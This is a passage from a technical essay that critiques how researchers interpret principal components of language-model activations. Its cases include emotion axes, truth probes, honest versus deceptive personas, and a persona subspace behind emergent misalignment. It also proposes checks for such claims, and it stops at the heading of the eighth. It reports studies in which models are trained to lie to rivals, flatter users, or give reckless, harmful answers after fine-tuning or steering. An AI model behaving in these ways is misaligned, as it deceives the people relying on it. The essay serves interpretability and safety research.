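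At the layer two-thirds of the way through the model, PC1 explains 26.7% of the variance and runs from emotions like cheerful to emotions like terrified. For the 45 emotions with human ratings, positions on PC1 correlate with pleasantness at 0.72, and positions on PC2 correlate with arousal at 0.67. The arousal result is fragile, since arousal no longer aligned with PC2 when Hollowell ran PCA on just those 45 emotions. PC2 and PC3 explain similar shares of the variance (13.4% and 11.6%), so changing the list of emotions can easily rotate them into each other.

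Hollowell then ran the same analysis on Gemma's word embeddings, before any layer had processed the text. The table compares the results with those for groups of layers. For the layers before 27, the arousal figures are absolute values because the sign was unstable.

| Where in Gemma | Variance explained by PC1 | PC1 and pleasantness | PC2 and arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 23% | 0.48 | 0.18 |
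| Layers 0–11 | 29% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Layers 12–21 | 35% | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Layers 22–26 | 29% | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Layers 27–34 | 27% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Layers 35–40 | 27% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Layers 41–45 | 32% | 0.65 | 0.65 |

PC1 explains the most variance in layers 12 to 21, but it matches pleasantness much less closely there than in later layers. A larger component is therefore not necessarily easier to interpret. The embeddings also contain a good part of the valence dimension because happy and frightening stories use different words, even though none of the 300 sampled stories that Hollowell checked by hand named its own emotion. A persona study could run the same baseline on its characters' responses to see how much of PC1 comes from vocabulary.

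In other studies, too, valence is easier to find than arousal. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.89 between PC1 and valence at an early layer, while arousal is spread over several later components. The valence ratings come from the model itself, for 27 emotion words, so the correlation shows consistency within the model more than agreement with people. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) finds a median correlation of 0.90 between PC1 and human valence ratings across 21 sets of vectors from models that process images and text. But each set has only six emotions, and high correlations are common with so few points. The first two components explain more than half of the variance in every set, but six centred vectors have at most five components, so any two would explain 40% even if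 the variance were spread evenly.

Valence is the better-replicated dimension, but in Gemma, arousal is better evidence of something the network computes. PC2 explains only half as much variance as PC1, but its correlation with arousal rises from 0.18 in the embeddings to 0.67 two-thirds of the way through the model. Word choice alone cannot easily explain that rise.

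## Truth, deception and recklessness: components from contrasts the experimenter chose

Lu and colleagues drew up a broad list of characters and then looked at what PC1 separated. Researchers who study one property, such as whether a model is lying, usually instead collect text in which that property varies and try to keep everything else the same. A large component along the property is then unsurprising, because the researchers built that variance into the data. It is harder to show that the component reflects the property and not something else that varied with it.

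### Looking for truth in pairs of statements

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find what a model represents as true, even when it gives false answers, without using correct answers as labels. They wrote out each yes-or-no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", so that one version was true and the other false. They recorded the model's activation at the last token of each version, $\phi_i^+$ for "Yes" and $\phi_i^-$ for "No".

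The versions also end in different words. To remove this difference, the researchers subtracted the average "Yes" activation $\mu^+$ from the first and the average "No" activation $\mu^-$ from the second. They then ran PCA on the differences within pairs:

$$d_i = (\phi_i^+ - \mu^+) - (\phi_i^- - \mu^-)$$

Anything both versions share, such as the subject of the question, should cancel. Burns and colleagues expected what remained to relate mainly to truth, so they answered each question by whether its PC1 score was positive or negative.

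This gave the right answer 70.1% of the time, averaged over five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a classifier trained on the correct answers was right 83.7% of the time. The researchers' main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), reached 71.2%. CCS looks for a direction that gives the two versions confident probabilities of being true that add up to one. Since the sign of a direction is arbitrary, the researchers used whichever labelling scored better on the test set, so the lowest possible score is 50%. They concluded that truth is often a salient feature of a model's activations.

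*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) tested this by planting irrelevant features. In one experiment, one statement in each pair called a film review positive and the other called it negative, and the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of both. In the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, PC1 then predicted the added word very well but the review's sentiment only at chance. In another experiment, the researchers included a randomly chosen opinion from an expert called Alice in the prompt, and PC1 predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment.

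At first sight, the added word should cancel, because it is the same in both versions of a pair. It can survive if it changes how the two versions differ. Suppose that the difference between the "positive" and "negative" versions is $\delta_B$ in texts ending in "Banana" and $\delta_S$ in texts ending in "Shed". With equal numbers of each, subtracting the means leaves $\eta = (\delta_B - \delta_S)/2$ for "Banana" and $-\eta$ for "Shed". If truth contributes a vector $\tau$, each difference is

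$$d_i = t_i\tau + h_i\eta + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $t_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on the correct answer, $h_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on the added word, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. If $\tau$ and $\eta$ are perpendicular and the answer is unrelated to the word, PC1 points along the longer of the two vectors. With lengths of 2 for truth and 3 for the word, the variances are 4 and 9. PC1 then gives no information about the correct answer, and truth appears as PC2.

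The proportions also matter, as in population genetics. If only a tenth of the reviews ended in "Banana", the variance from the word would fall to 3.24 and truth would become PC1.

Farquhar and colleagues' plots fit this explanation, because the reviews still form visible groups by sentiment within the larger groups for the added word. A classifier trained on correct labels also still worked well. So the information about sentiment was still present after the features were planted, but it was no longer in the largest component.

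The consistency condition in CCS doesn't solve the problem, because any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it. A probe can assign a probability of 1 to the first version of a question and 0 to the second when the property is present, and the reverse when it is absent. These probabilities are confident and add up to one. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA gave similar answers in practice, so the condition seems to contribute little.

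PCA did better when Alice's opinion was only implicit. Farquhar and colleagues wrote examples in which Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs then predicted Alice's wrong answers, while PCA mostly gave the correct ones. An instruction-tuned model also needed a more emphatic opinion from Alice before the effect was clear. The researchers note that the component they matched to Alice's opinion may only track whether two words in the prompt are the same, so even a planted feature is hard to identify.

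### Later work on truth directions

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the two means removes only the most salient difference within a pair, and that the next most salient difference may not be knowledge. It proposes clustering the activations and normalising each cluster separately. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* and concluded that it did not change their overall findings.

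Canavan and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In a set of public political statements, nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. The exceptions combined many principal components, which suggests that some of the information about truth was in smaller ones.

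There may also be several truth directions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, on five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Probes trained on one kind, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds, worked well on the others but scored only about 0.55 on lies that the model told to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together worked on all of them.

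This general direction was useful for detection but not for control. Steering along it slightly reduced the model's confidence in correct answers relative to wrong ones, while steering along directions for particular kinds of truth increased that confidence. So the model may not rely on a component even if it reappears across many datasets.

Ying and colleagues also predicted how well probes would transfer by measuring the angle between them, using a cosine that gives more weight to directions in which the data vary. This weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Persona researchers could use the same measure to compare components from different lists of characters.

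The choice of contrast can cause problems even when the labels are correct. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained Gemma 2 9B on a game where it had to report a secret 0 or 1 truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A truth probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so its rankings were almost perfectly reversed. This could suggest that the model had learned to hide the truth.

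But with allies, the true number and the answer the game requires are always the same, so the probe could have learned either. With rivals they are opposites, and there the same probe has an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for the truth. It had about twice as many examples and may have read a copy of the number from the prompt, but its success shows that the information was still there. When two labels always coincide in the training data, those data can't show which one a probe has learned, a problem Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing.

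### Honest and deceptive characters

A PCA on two opposed groups of characters has the same problem, because any other difference between the groups coincides with the intended contrast. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars built role vectors in Llama 3.2 3B for eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. They added a default assistant for comparison. All the characters answered the same ten questions about what to disclose at work, under two versions of their instructions. The researchers did the same for five sycophantic characters, who flatter the user, and five who don't.

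PC1 separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones, and the sycophantic from the non-sycophantic. We would expect this even if the groups were barely different. Suppose that the averages of the deceptive and honest groups are a distance $D$ apart, and that each of the 15 characters also differs from its group's average by a distance $s$, in a direction of its own that is perpendicular to the others. The eigenvalues are then

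$$\lambda_1 = \frac{8 \times 7}{15^2}D^2 + \frac{s^2}{15}, \qquad \lambda_2 = \dots = \lambda_{14} = \frac{s^2}{15}$$

All the characters in a group have the same position on PC1, so PC1 separates the groups perfectly for any $D$ above zero. If $D$ is a quarter of $s$, for example, PC1 explains 8.7% of the variance, compared with 7.0% for each of the other components. In that case, 19% of PC1's squared length lies along the real difference between the groups, and the other 81% comes from peculiarities of these 15 characters.

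Real characters don't differ so tidily, so a real difference between groups must be large enough for PC1 to show it. But a clean plot is still weak evidence, because the groups may also differ in length and style, like the roles in the Assistant Axis study. Archivists and fact-checkers, for example, may write longer and plainer answers than spin doctors. The default assistant's vector fell near the honest group, which would fit either explanation.

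Transfer to other data is more informative. Mahadik and Skapars used five datasets on deception and five on sycophancy, none of which had contributed to the role vectors. They first scored the responses by their positions on PC1, without further training. Both PC1 and the contrast vector between the two groups did better than guessing on many of the datasets. PC1 must therefore capture more than peculiarities of the characters or the ten questions.

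They also trained probes on just the positions along the first three persona components and compared them with ordinary probes, which were trained on the whole activation. When the training and test datasets differed, the three-component probes did better for most pairs of datasets, particularly where the ordinary probe had done badly. They did worse for some pairs where the ordinary probe already worked well, and in some cases where the probe was trained and tested on the same dataset. The drop within a dataset is not surprising, since keeping only three numbers discards information that is useful there.

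Persona components could improve a probe just by reducing its number of inputs. The training sets have between 84 and 599 examples, while a full activation has thousands of coordinates, so an ordinary probe can easily overfit. Mahadik and Skapars therefore also trained probes on random directions and on principal components of the datasets themselves. If the persona components do better than both, the characters must contribute something beyond fewer inputs or higher variance.

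These controls are useful but incomplete. The random comparison uses a single direction, which is not a fair match for three persona components. The dataset components are a harder test, but the researchers plot that comparison without stating an average advantage. Some test sets are also very small. With 22 examples, half of them positive, the AUROC of a probe that guesses at random has a standard deviation of about 0.13.

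The researchers also explored several other families of deceptive characters. If results on the ten datasets influenced which family they chose, the reported transfer would be overstated. Their checks on an 8-billion-parameter model are only secondary evidence, because they built the axis from the smaller model's responses.

Even strong transfer would not establish what PC1 measures, because the characters and the datasets could share a confound. For example, people and models may write evasively when they deceive, so a component for evasive wording could detect deception in many datasets without representing an intention to deceive. The sycophancy data fell into two clusters, with good transfer within each and poor transfer between them. Mahadik and Skapars say that such clusters may be distinct persona states or "artifacts of how we construct the persona axis". Three of the five datasets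 come from the same benchmark, which could also explain part of the pattern.

Using several components can recover parts of a persona that one direction misses, though the problem of choosing the contrast remains. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* trains a classifier to recognise a persona, removes the direction it uses, and repeats this until the classifier can only guess. In Llama 3 8B, the resulting subspace could reduce emoji use by 54% or increase it by 71%, compared with 34% and 26% for a direction from PCA. For a persona that writes in capitals, the PCA direction weakened the trait when it was meant to strengthen it, and vice versa, possibly because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary.

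### The same response with two descriptions of its writer

A better approach is to remove the differences in wording. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to generate one response to each question under a neutral prompt. Nadaf then ran the model on each response twice, once with a system prompt that described the writer as someone who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance, and once with a system prompt that described the writer as careful and helpful. Nadaf averaged the activations over the response tokens in each run and took the difference between the two averages. An automatic check confirmed that the response tokens were identical in both runs.

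The difference therefore can't come from the response's vocabulary, length or subject, all of which could affect the role vectors in the Assistant Axis study. But it can still come from the prompts, because activations at later tokens depend on them. Those activations may partly carry the meaning of words like "dangerously" without representing any character. The neutral response may also fit the careful writer better than the reckless one, in which case the difference would partly reflect that mismatch. As Nadaf notes, the method shows that the description affects the activations, but not that the model would behave accordingly.

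Nadaf used 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) and recorded the difference between reckless and cautious activations at 24 layers, giving 288 difference vectors per domain. The first four directions from a singular value decomposition of these vectors form the persona subspace for that domain. This resembles PCA, but Nadaf doesn't report subtracting the average difference first. The first direction should therefore lie close to that average, which is the contrast vector between reckless and cautious. The result can't show whether recklessness would be a leading component among hundreds of varied characters.

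To compare two subspaces, Nadaf used the average squared cosine of the angles between them:

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{k}\lVert U_a^{\top}U_b \rVert_F^2$$

The columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the two subspaces, and $k$ is the number of directions in each. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. For random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space, it averages 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The persona subspaces of different domains had an average overlap of 0.513, 657 times as large.

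That multiple is less impressive than it sounds. Nadaf also used the same procedure and equally varied prompts to build subspaces for contrasts of topic and of style, such as formal versus casual. The last column of the table compares the eight-dimensional subspaces that best summarise all four domains.

| Contrast | Overlap between domains | Multiple of random overlap | Overlap with the persona subspace |
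|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.513 | 657 | – |
| Style | 0.801 | 1,025 | 0.182 |
| Topic | 0.455 | 582 | 0.097 |

All three contrasts exceed the random value by a factor of hundreds, so this comparison provides little evidence about persona in particular. Reusing similar prompts in four domains seems to be enough to produce values this high. Style overlaps even more than persona, and Nadaf's explanation is that formal and casual writing differ in much the same way in every domain.

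The overlap of 0.182 between persona and style is more useful. Nadaf had decided in advance to treat persona as a separate structure only if this value was below 0.30, and concludes that about 82% of the persona subspace lies outside the style subspace. The two subspaces are different, but the overlap is an average of eight squared cosines, and only one or two of the cosines are large. The squares sum to about 1.46 (8 × 0.182) and none can exceed 1, so two must be large, with squares averaging around 0.7. Persona and style therefore nearly share two directions and have little in common in the other six.

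If the shared directions are also the strongest, style could account for much more than 18% of the difference between the reckless and cautious readings. Within each domain, the first persona direction alone accounts for 43% to 50% of the summed squared length of the difference vectors. A weighted overlap would show how much of the persona contrast lies in the style subspace.

### Removing and injecting the subspace

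Nadaf then tested whether the subspace matters for emergent misalignment. The intervention used versions of the persona subspace from three layers, each with up to four dimensions. While fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice, Nadaf removed the part of each activation that lay in the subspace:

$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^{\top}h$$

The columns of $Q$ span the subspace at that layer. Nadaf switched the removal off before testing the model, so any effect had to come from what the model had learned. A judging model rated answers to questions outside finance. Ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Fine-tuning with the persona subspace removed produced no misaligned answers in 2,100, while removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. The results were similar when Nadaf trained for a second pass through the data or used bad advice about extreme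 sports.

The random control shows that removing four arbitrary dimensions isn't enough, but it doesn't closely match the persona subspace. A random four-dimensional subspace contains on average only 0.08% of an activation's squared length, and the persona subspace contains much more. Nadaf drew only one random subspace and did not test one that the model uses as heavily as the persona subspace. Removing the style and topic subspaces would be a harder comparison, since they come from the same procedure.

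General damage to the model is unlikely to explain why the misaligned answers disappeared, because its answers became more coherent. The persona subspace's overlap with the Assistant direction (an average cosine of 0.565) doesn't explain it either, because the misaligned answers still disappeared when Nadaf first made the subspace perpendicular to that direction.

The most serious problem is that the removal also eliminated the behaviour the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. The model normally gave bad financial advice in 90.2% of the relevant answers, but it gave none after training with the subspace removed, although Nadaf had required the figure to stay within five percentage points. The experiment therefore did not separate broad misalignment from the narrow habit of giving bad advice. The removal might have blocked something specific to misalignment, or it might have stopped the model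 from learning to play any bad character. A harmless fine-tune kept its trained behaviour under the same removal, but this is only weakly reassuring because Nadaf measured that behaviour with the same alignment score.

The timing of the removal also mattered. Removing the subspace while an already misaligned model generated its answers reduced misalignment by only 36%. After training, the behaviour may depend on other directions too.

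For the opposite test, Nadaf injected the first direction of the subspace into the original model, without fine-tuning. The strength of each injection is measured as a fraction of the typical length of an activation.

| Dose | Misaligned, persona direction | Coherent, persona direction | Misaligned, random direction | Coherent, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
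| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 86.9% |

The rise to 45.4% is strong evidence that this direction can change the model's behaviour while its answers remain coherent. The figure falls at 0.50 because hardly any answers are still coherent and the judge counts only coherent answers as misaligned, so the fall is not a recovery. In the last row, the persona direction destroys coherence while the random one mostly preserves it, which shows that equal doses can differ in how much they disrupt the model. A better control would be another meaningful direction, such as one for style, at a dose that affects the model about as much.

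Injection also can't show that the direction represents a single trait. The prompts used to find it described a writer as both reckless and harmful, so the direction could combine a disregard for risk with a wish to do harm. Contrasting a reckless but well-meaning writer with a careful but malicious one would help separate the two traits.

All of Nadaf's results come from one model. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) provides some support from other sizes of Qwen2.5, where keeping fine-tuning perpendicular to a persona direction also reduced misalignment. In the 32-billion-parameter model, training a small set of added weights on insecure code produced 3.4% misaligned answers, while training all the weights on the same data produced 0.3%. A model may therefore have a persona direction that some kinds of fine-tuning don't use.

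Nadaf extracted the subspace before any harmful fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning can't have created it. But Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had already been trained as an assistant, which could have created it, and Nadaf did not test the base model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) shows that related directions can exist without assistant training. In models that had no such training, a vector computed from descriptions of an evil character made descriptions, dialogues and narration significantly more evil. Repeating Nadaf's extraction, removal and injection on the base Qwen2.5-14B would test whether the same is true of recklessness.

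## How the cases compare, and the checks they imply

The table compares the main cases. The last column shows whether repeating the study with the same design and new data would expose a wrong interpretation.

| Case | Reading of PC1 | Another possible source | What settled it, or would | Would repetition expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant Axis | Likeness to the default Assistant | Near-duplicate professional roles; plain versus theatrical writing | Rebalanced lists; roles that cross style with character | No |
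| Granularity Axis | Social scale | A list with five levels of scale | Lists with no such levels | No |
| Genetic maps of Europe | Spread of farmers | Gradual mixing between neighbours | Ancient DNA | No |
| Averages of random measurements | Distinct groups | Noise in the averages | Cross-validation | Yes |
| Activations on ordinary text | Some property of the text | A few oversized coordinates | Dropping the first token; standardising | No |
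| Intelligence tests | One general ability | Many small abilities that tests share | Changing one cause and seeing which scores move | No |
| Questionnaires for models | A personality trait | Agreeing with any statement | Reverse-keyed items | No |
| Pairs of true and false answers | Truth | An added word or a character's opinion | Planting such features on purpose | No |
| Deceptive and honest characters | Deception | Evasive wording; peculiarities of 15 characters | Characters matched for style; new datasets | Only in part |
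| Reckless and careful descriptions | A reckless persona | The wording of the descriptions | Contrasts that separate recklessness from malice | No |

### Why wrong readings replicate

Suppose that a character's measured position on PC1 is the sum of three uncorrelated parts. One comes from the character, with variance $\sigma_c^2$ across the list. Another comes from the design, such as the prompts or the typical length of each character's answers, with variance $\sigma_d^2$. The rest is sampling error, with variance $\sigma_e^2$. A second study with the same design draws new errors but keeps the other two parts, so the positions in the two studies correlate at

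$$r = \frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_d^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

With variances of 1 for character, 3 for design and 0.1 for error, the correlation is 0.98, although character accounts for only 24% of the variance. Collecting more responses reduces the error and raises the correlation toward 1, but doesn't reduce the design variance. By this formula, the correlations above 0.92 between models in the Assistant Axis study suggest that sampling error is less than about 8% of the variance along PC1, but they don't show how the rest is split between character and design.

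Even pure noise can seem to replicate if we compare only plots. Bookstein's random numbers produced a neat triangle every time, but along a different combination of measurements for each new set. Researchers should therefore compare the directions themselves, or the positions of the same characters along them.

A researcher has to change the design to expose its effects, and most of the following checks do this in some way. They are ordered roughly from reanalyses of existing data to new experiments. Before running each one, a researcher should decide which result would count as a failure.

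### Eight checks

#### 1. Change the list of characters

The easiest version of this check uses the existing role vectors. The researcher keeps one vector per role, merges near-synonyms, and reruns PCA with different weights for broad families of characters, because the three-family example showed that proportions alone can decide which contrast comes first. The stronger version uses a new list of roles that someone else draws up by another method, such as taking them from novels or from user requests. It counts against the claim if a modest change in the weights puts another contrast first, or if the new list gives a PC1 with a low cosine similarity to the old one.

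*The Granularity Axis* allows a close comparison with Lu and colleagues' study because both included Qwen3-32B, asked it the same 240 questions and analysed its middle layer. With the 75 social roles in *The Granularity Axis*, from a worried parent to the president of the World Bank, PC1 explains 46% of the variance and has a cosine of 0.98 with the direction from small to large scale. The default Assistant scores higher than only about 44% of the roles on that direction, whereas with Lu and colleagues' 275 roles it was almost at the end of PC1. Since the model was the same, its size can't explain why the two studies found different main components.

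We can use this check to find the range of lists for which a claim holds, but not to decide which list is right. The 75 roles are no more neutral than the 275, since the researchers chose 15 for each of five levels of scale.

#### 2. Split the roles, questions and prompts

The researcher randomly splits the roles into halves, computes PC1 from each half, and takes the absolute cosine between the two. Repeating this a few hundred times gives a distribution of cosines. Splitting the questions, and then the prompts, shows whether PC1 depends on a few of either. In these splits both halves contain the same roles, so the researcher can also correlate the roles' positions on PC1 between the halves.

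Low cosines count against the claim, even if the roles at the ends of both components seem to fit the same interpretation. High cosines show only that PC1 is stable within this design. *The Granularity Axis* reports a related test. The researchers left out some of the prompts, questions or roles when building the small-to-large direction, and it still ranked the roles by scale, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.95. When they left out roles for Qwen3-8B, though, the averages for the five levels were no longer in perfect order.

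How stable PC1 can be depends on the gap between the first two eigenvalues. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix from one list, with largest eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2$, and let $\Sigma + E$ be the covariance matrix from another. The size of the change, $\lVert E\rVert$, is the largest absolute eigenvalue of $E$. Let $v$ and $w$ be the PC1s of $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma + E$, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them.

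Because $v$ is the direction of largest variance in the first list, turning away from it costs variance there:

$$w^{\top}\Sigma w \le \lambda_1 - (\lambda_1-\lambda_2)\sin^2\theta$$

But $w$ has the largest variance in the second list, so $w^{\top}(\Sigma+E)w \ge v^{\top}(\Sigma+E)v$. Combining the two inequalities gives

$$(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)\sin^2\theta \;\le\; w^{\top}Ew - v^{\top}Ev \;\le\; 2\lVert E\rVert\sin\theta$$

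The last step holds because $ww^{\top}-vv^{\top}$ has only two nonzero eigenvalues, $\sin\theta$ and $-\sin\theta$. Dividing by $\sin\theta$ leaves a version of a bound that Chandler Davis and William Kahan published in 1970:

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{2\lVert E\rVert}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}$$

Suppose $\lVert E\rVert = 1$ and $\lambda_1 = 10$. If $\lambda_2 = 8$, the right-hand side is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. A change of this size could lower the first eigenvalue to 9 and raise the second to 9, after which PC1 could point anywhere in the plane of the two. If $\lambda_2 = 4$, the sine is at most 0.33, so the angle is at most about 19 degrees and the cosine at least 0.94. PC1 has the same variance in both cases, so readers can't judge its stability from a paper that reports only that variance. They also need $\lambda_2$.

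The difference between the covariance matrices of two random halves of the list gives a rough estimate of $\lVert E\rVert$. This difference is about twice the sampling error of the full list, because each half is noisier and the two errors add. If the first two eigenvalues are close together but well above the third, the plane of PC1 and PC2 may be stable even though neither axis is. In that case, the researcher should compare planes and make claims about the two components together.

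#### 3. Vary the centring and scaling

A paper should state which vector the researchers subtracted, because that vector's offset from the mean can create a dominant component (see the derivation for centring). The natural variations to test are the plain mean of the roles, a mean that weights each family equally, and the mean of only the fully role-playing vectors. For each one, the researcher runs PCA on the raw vectors, on vectors scaled to length 1, and on standardised coordinates.

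The claim is weaker if the supposed character dimension leads in only one of these versions, particularly if that version centres on the default Assistant or leaves oversized coordinates in place. If the versions agree, neither the centring nor the oversized coordinates can explain the result, but the agreement doesn't show which scaling matches what the model computes with. Reblitz-Richardson warns that standardising can also flatten real differences between directions, so disagreement between versions is harder to interpret.

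#### 4. Compare with null models

The best-known null for the size of a component is parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965. He compared the eigenvalues of real data with those of random data of the same size, and kept only the components that were larger than their random counterparts. A common version shuffles each coordinate's values across the characters, independently of the other coordinates. This preserves each coordinate's variance but destroys the correlations between coordinates. PC1 passes if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the PC1 eigenvalues from a few hundred shuffles.

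If 200 people took the seven intelligence tests with correlations of 0.3, PC1 would have an eigenvalue of 2.8, while random data of this size would give at most about $(1+\sqrt{7/200})^2 = 1.4$. The other six components would have eigenvalues of 0.7, which fall below this limit. Parallel analysis therefore gives one component, whether the correlations come from a single general ability or from Thomson's many small bonds.

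Activations pass this test too easily because their coordinates are so strongly correlated that almost any set of activations will have a larger PC1 than independent coordinates would give. Reblitz-Richardson used the same kind of column shuffle as a reference for the effective number of dimensions at the last tokens before a model's answer. In four models, the real activations had only 4% to 8% as many effective dimensions as the shuffled ones.

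Shuffling the persona labels is a stricter check. For each question, the researcher assigns the responses to characters at random, averages them into false role vectors, and runs PCA. This keeps the covariance of individual responses and removes only their connection to the characters. The researcher should compare eigenvalues rather than percentages of variance explained, because the false role vectors vary much less overall. A PC1 that fails this check could be sampling noise, while one that passes shows only that the characters' responses differ somehow, perhaps just in vocabulary.

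A permutation test of whether two directions match has to repeat every step that used the labels. *The Granularity Axis* shows why, using 20,000 permutations of the roles' level labels. With the original direction held fixed, the ranking of the roles was far better than chance. The ranking was no longer significant when the direction was rebuilt from each set of shuffled labels, because with 75 roles in thousands of dimensions, even a contrast between arbitrary groups separates them well. The direction's match with PC1 remained significant in this stricter test.

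*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general form for such tests. It takes its name from a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. If $B$ runs of the null give the statistics $T_1,\dots,T_B$, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

This calculation is valid for any number of runs, and 20 runs are enough to give a p-value as low as 0.048. Suppose a researcher puts each of the 275 characters in the Assistant's place, and 20 of them match PC1 at least as well as the Assistant does. The p-value is then 21/276, or 0.08, so the Assistant's match would not be significant at the conventional 5% level.

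The choice of null matters as much as the formula. *Dead Salmons* recommends several nulls, including networks with random weights. Classifiers that read the activations of BERT, an older language model, recognised sentiment in film reviews much better than chance, but they weren't significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 randomised copies of the model. Random networks are a strict null for classifiers but a lenient one for PCA, as the massive activations in Pythia-160M showed. The paper also suggests randomly rotating all activations, but this can't test the size of PC1 because a rotation leaves every eigenvalue unchanged.

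#### 5. Remove length, register and norm

The researcher can use the same number of tokens from every response, fit and subtract the effects of length and vector norm, and ask all characters to answer in the same plain style. Extracting activations from identical text, as in Nadaf's study of recklessness, is a stricter control. If PC1 disappears under these controls, or the roles at its ends change, that counts against the claim that it reflects a real character dimension.

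*The Granularity Axis* includes two tests of this kind in its 8-billion-parameter models. In one, the models read the same continuation under each role's instructions, and the roles kept their order, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.96. In the other, the researchers varied the scale of the actor, from one person to a national authority, independently of emotional tone and formality. While the models read the shared text, asking for formal language moved the activations along the axis about half as far in Qwen, and about 60% as far in Llama, as going from the smallest scale to the largest. After allowing for tone, formality and subject, scale explained 94% and 74% of the remaining variation at the end of the role's instructions, but only 4% and 15% during the shared text. The order of the roles was therefore robust, but much of the difference between them appeared close to the words that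 described the role.

A component that disappears under these controls may still have reflected character, as in the case of curt characters and short answers.

#### 6. Compare with an independent contrast

The contrast should come from characters and questions that were not used in the PCA, ideally with labels from people who haven't seen the PCA results. The researcher then measures the cosine between the contrast and PC1 and compares it with a null distribution built by swapping in other characters. If arbitrary characters match PC1 equally well, or a contrast in style matches it better, that is evidence against the claim.

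In *The Granularity Axis*, five raters who had not seen the original labels assigned the same level to 88% of the roles. Rebuilding the contrast from their labels gave cosines of 0.97 to 0.99 with PC1 in four models. This makes it unlikely that the researchers' own labelling produced the match, but the researchers had still chosen the roles. A match shows only that two directions overlap, so if the contrast mixes character with style, PC1 may too.

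#### 7. Predict behaviour on unseen tasks

The researcher should fix the direction, layer, sign and any threshold before looking at the new tasks. Useful comparisons include PC2, random directions and a simple text property such as length. If PC1 predicts no better than these, the claim has little practical value even if the component is real.

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* also tested components from a combined list of deceptive and sycophantic characters. Probes on these components often transferred better between deception and sycophancy datasets than probes on whole activations, with the largest gains where the whole-activation probes had transferred poorly. This is encouraging, though a style shared by the two kinds of character could also explain the better transfer.

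Accurate prediction also doesn't show that a model uses a direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted linear probes that predicted people's birth years from their names in Llama-2-7B. They then replaced one person's position along the probe's direction with another's and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. Swapping along the most accurate probe's direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no swap. A probe with a penalty on large weights predicted less accurately, but swapping along its direction reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction optimised for the intervention.

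They explain this with the weight that a probe gives to each principal component of the activations, where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty:

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance along the component} + \lambda/n}$$

Without the penalty, a tiny accidental covariance produces a huge weight when the variance is also tiny. PC1 is less prone to this problem because its variance is large by definition, but large variance doesn't mean the model uses PC1.

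#### 8. Intervene, with matched controls

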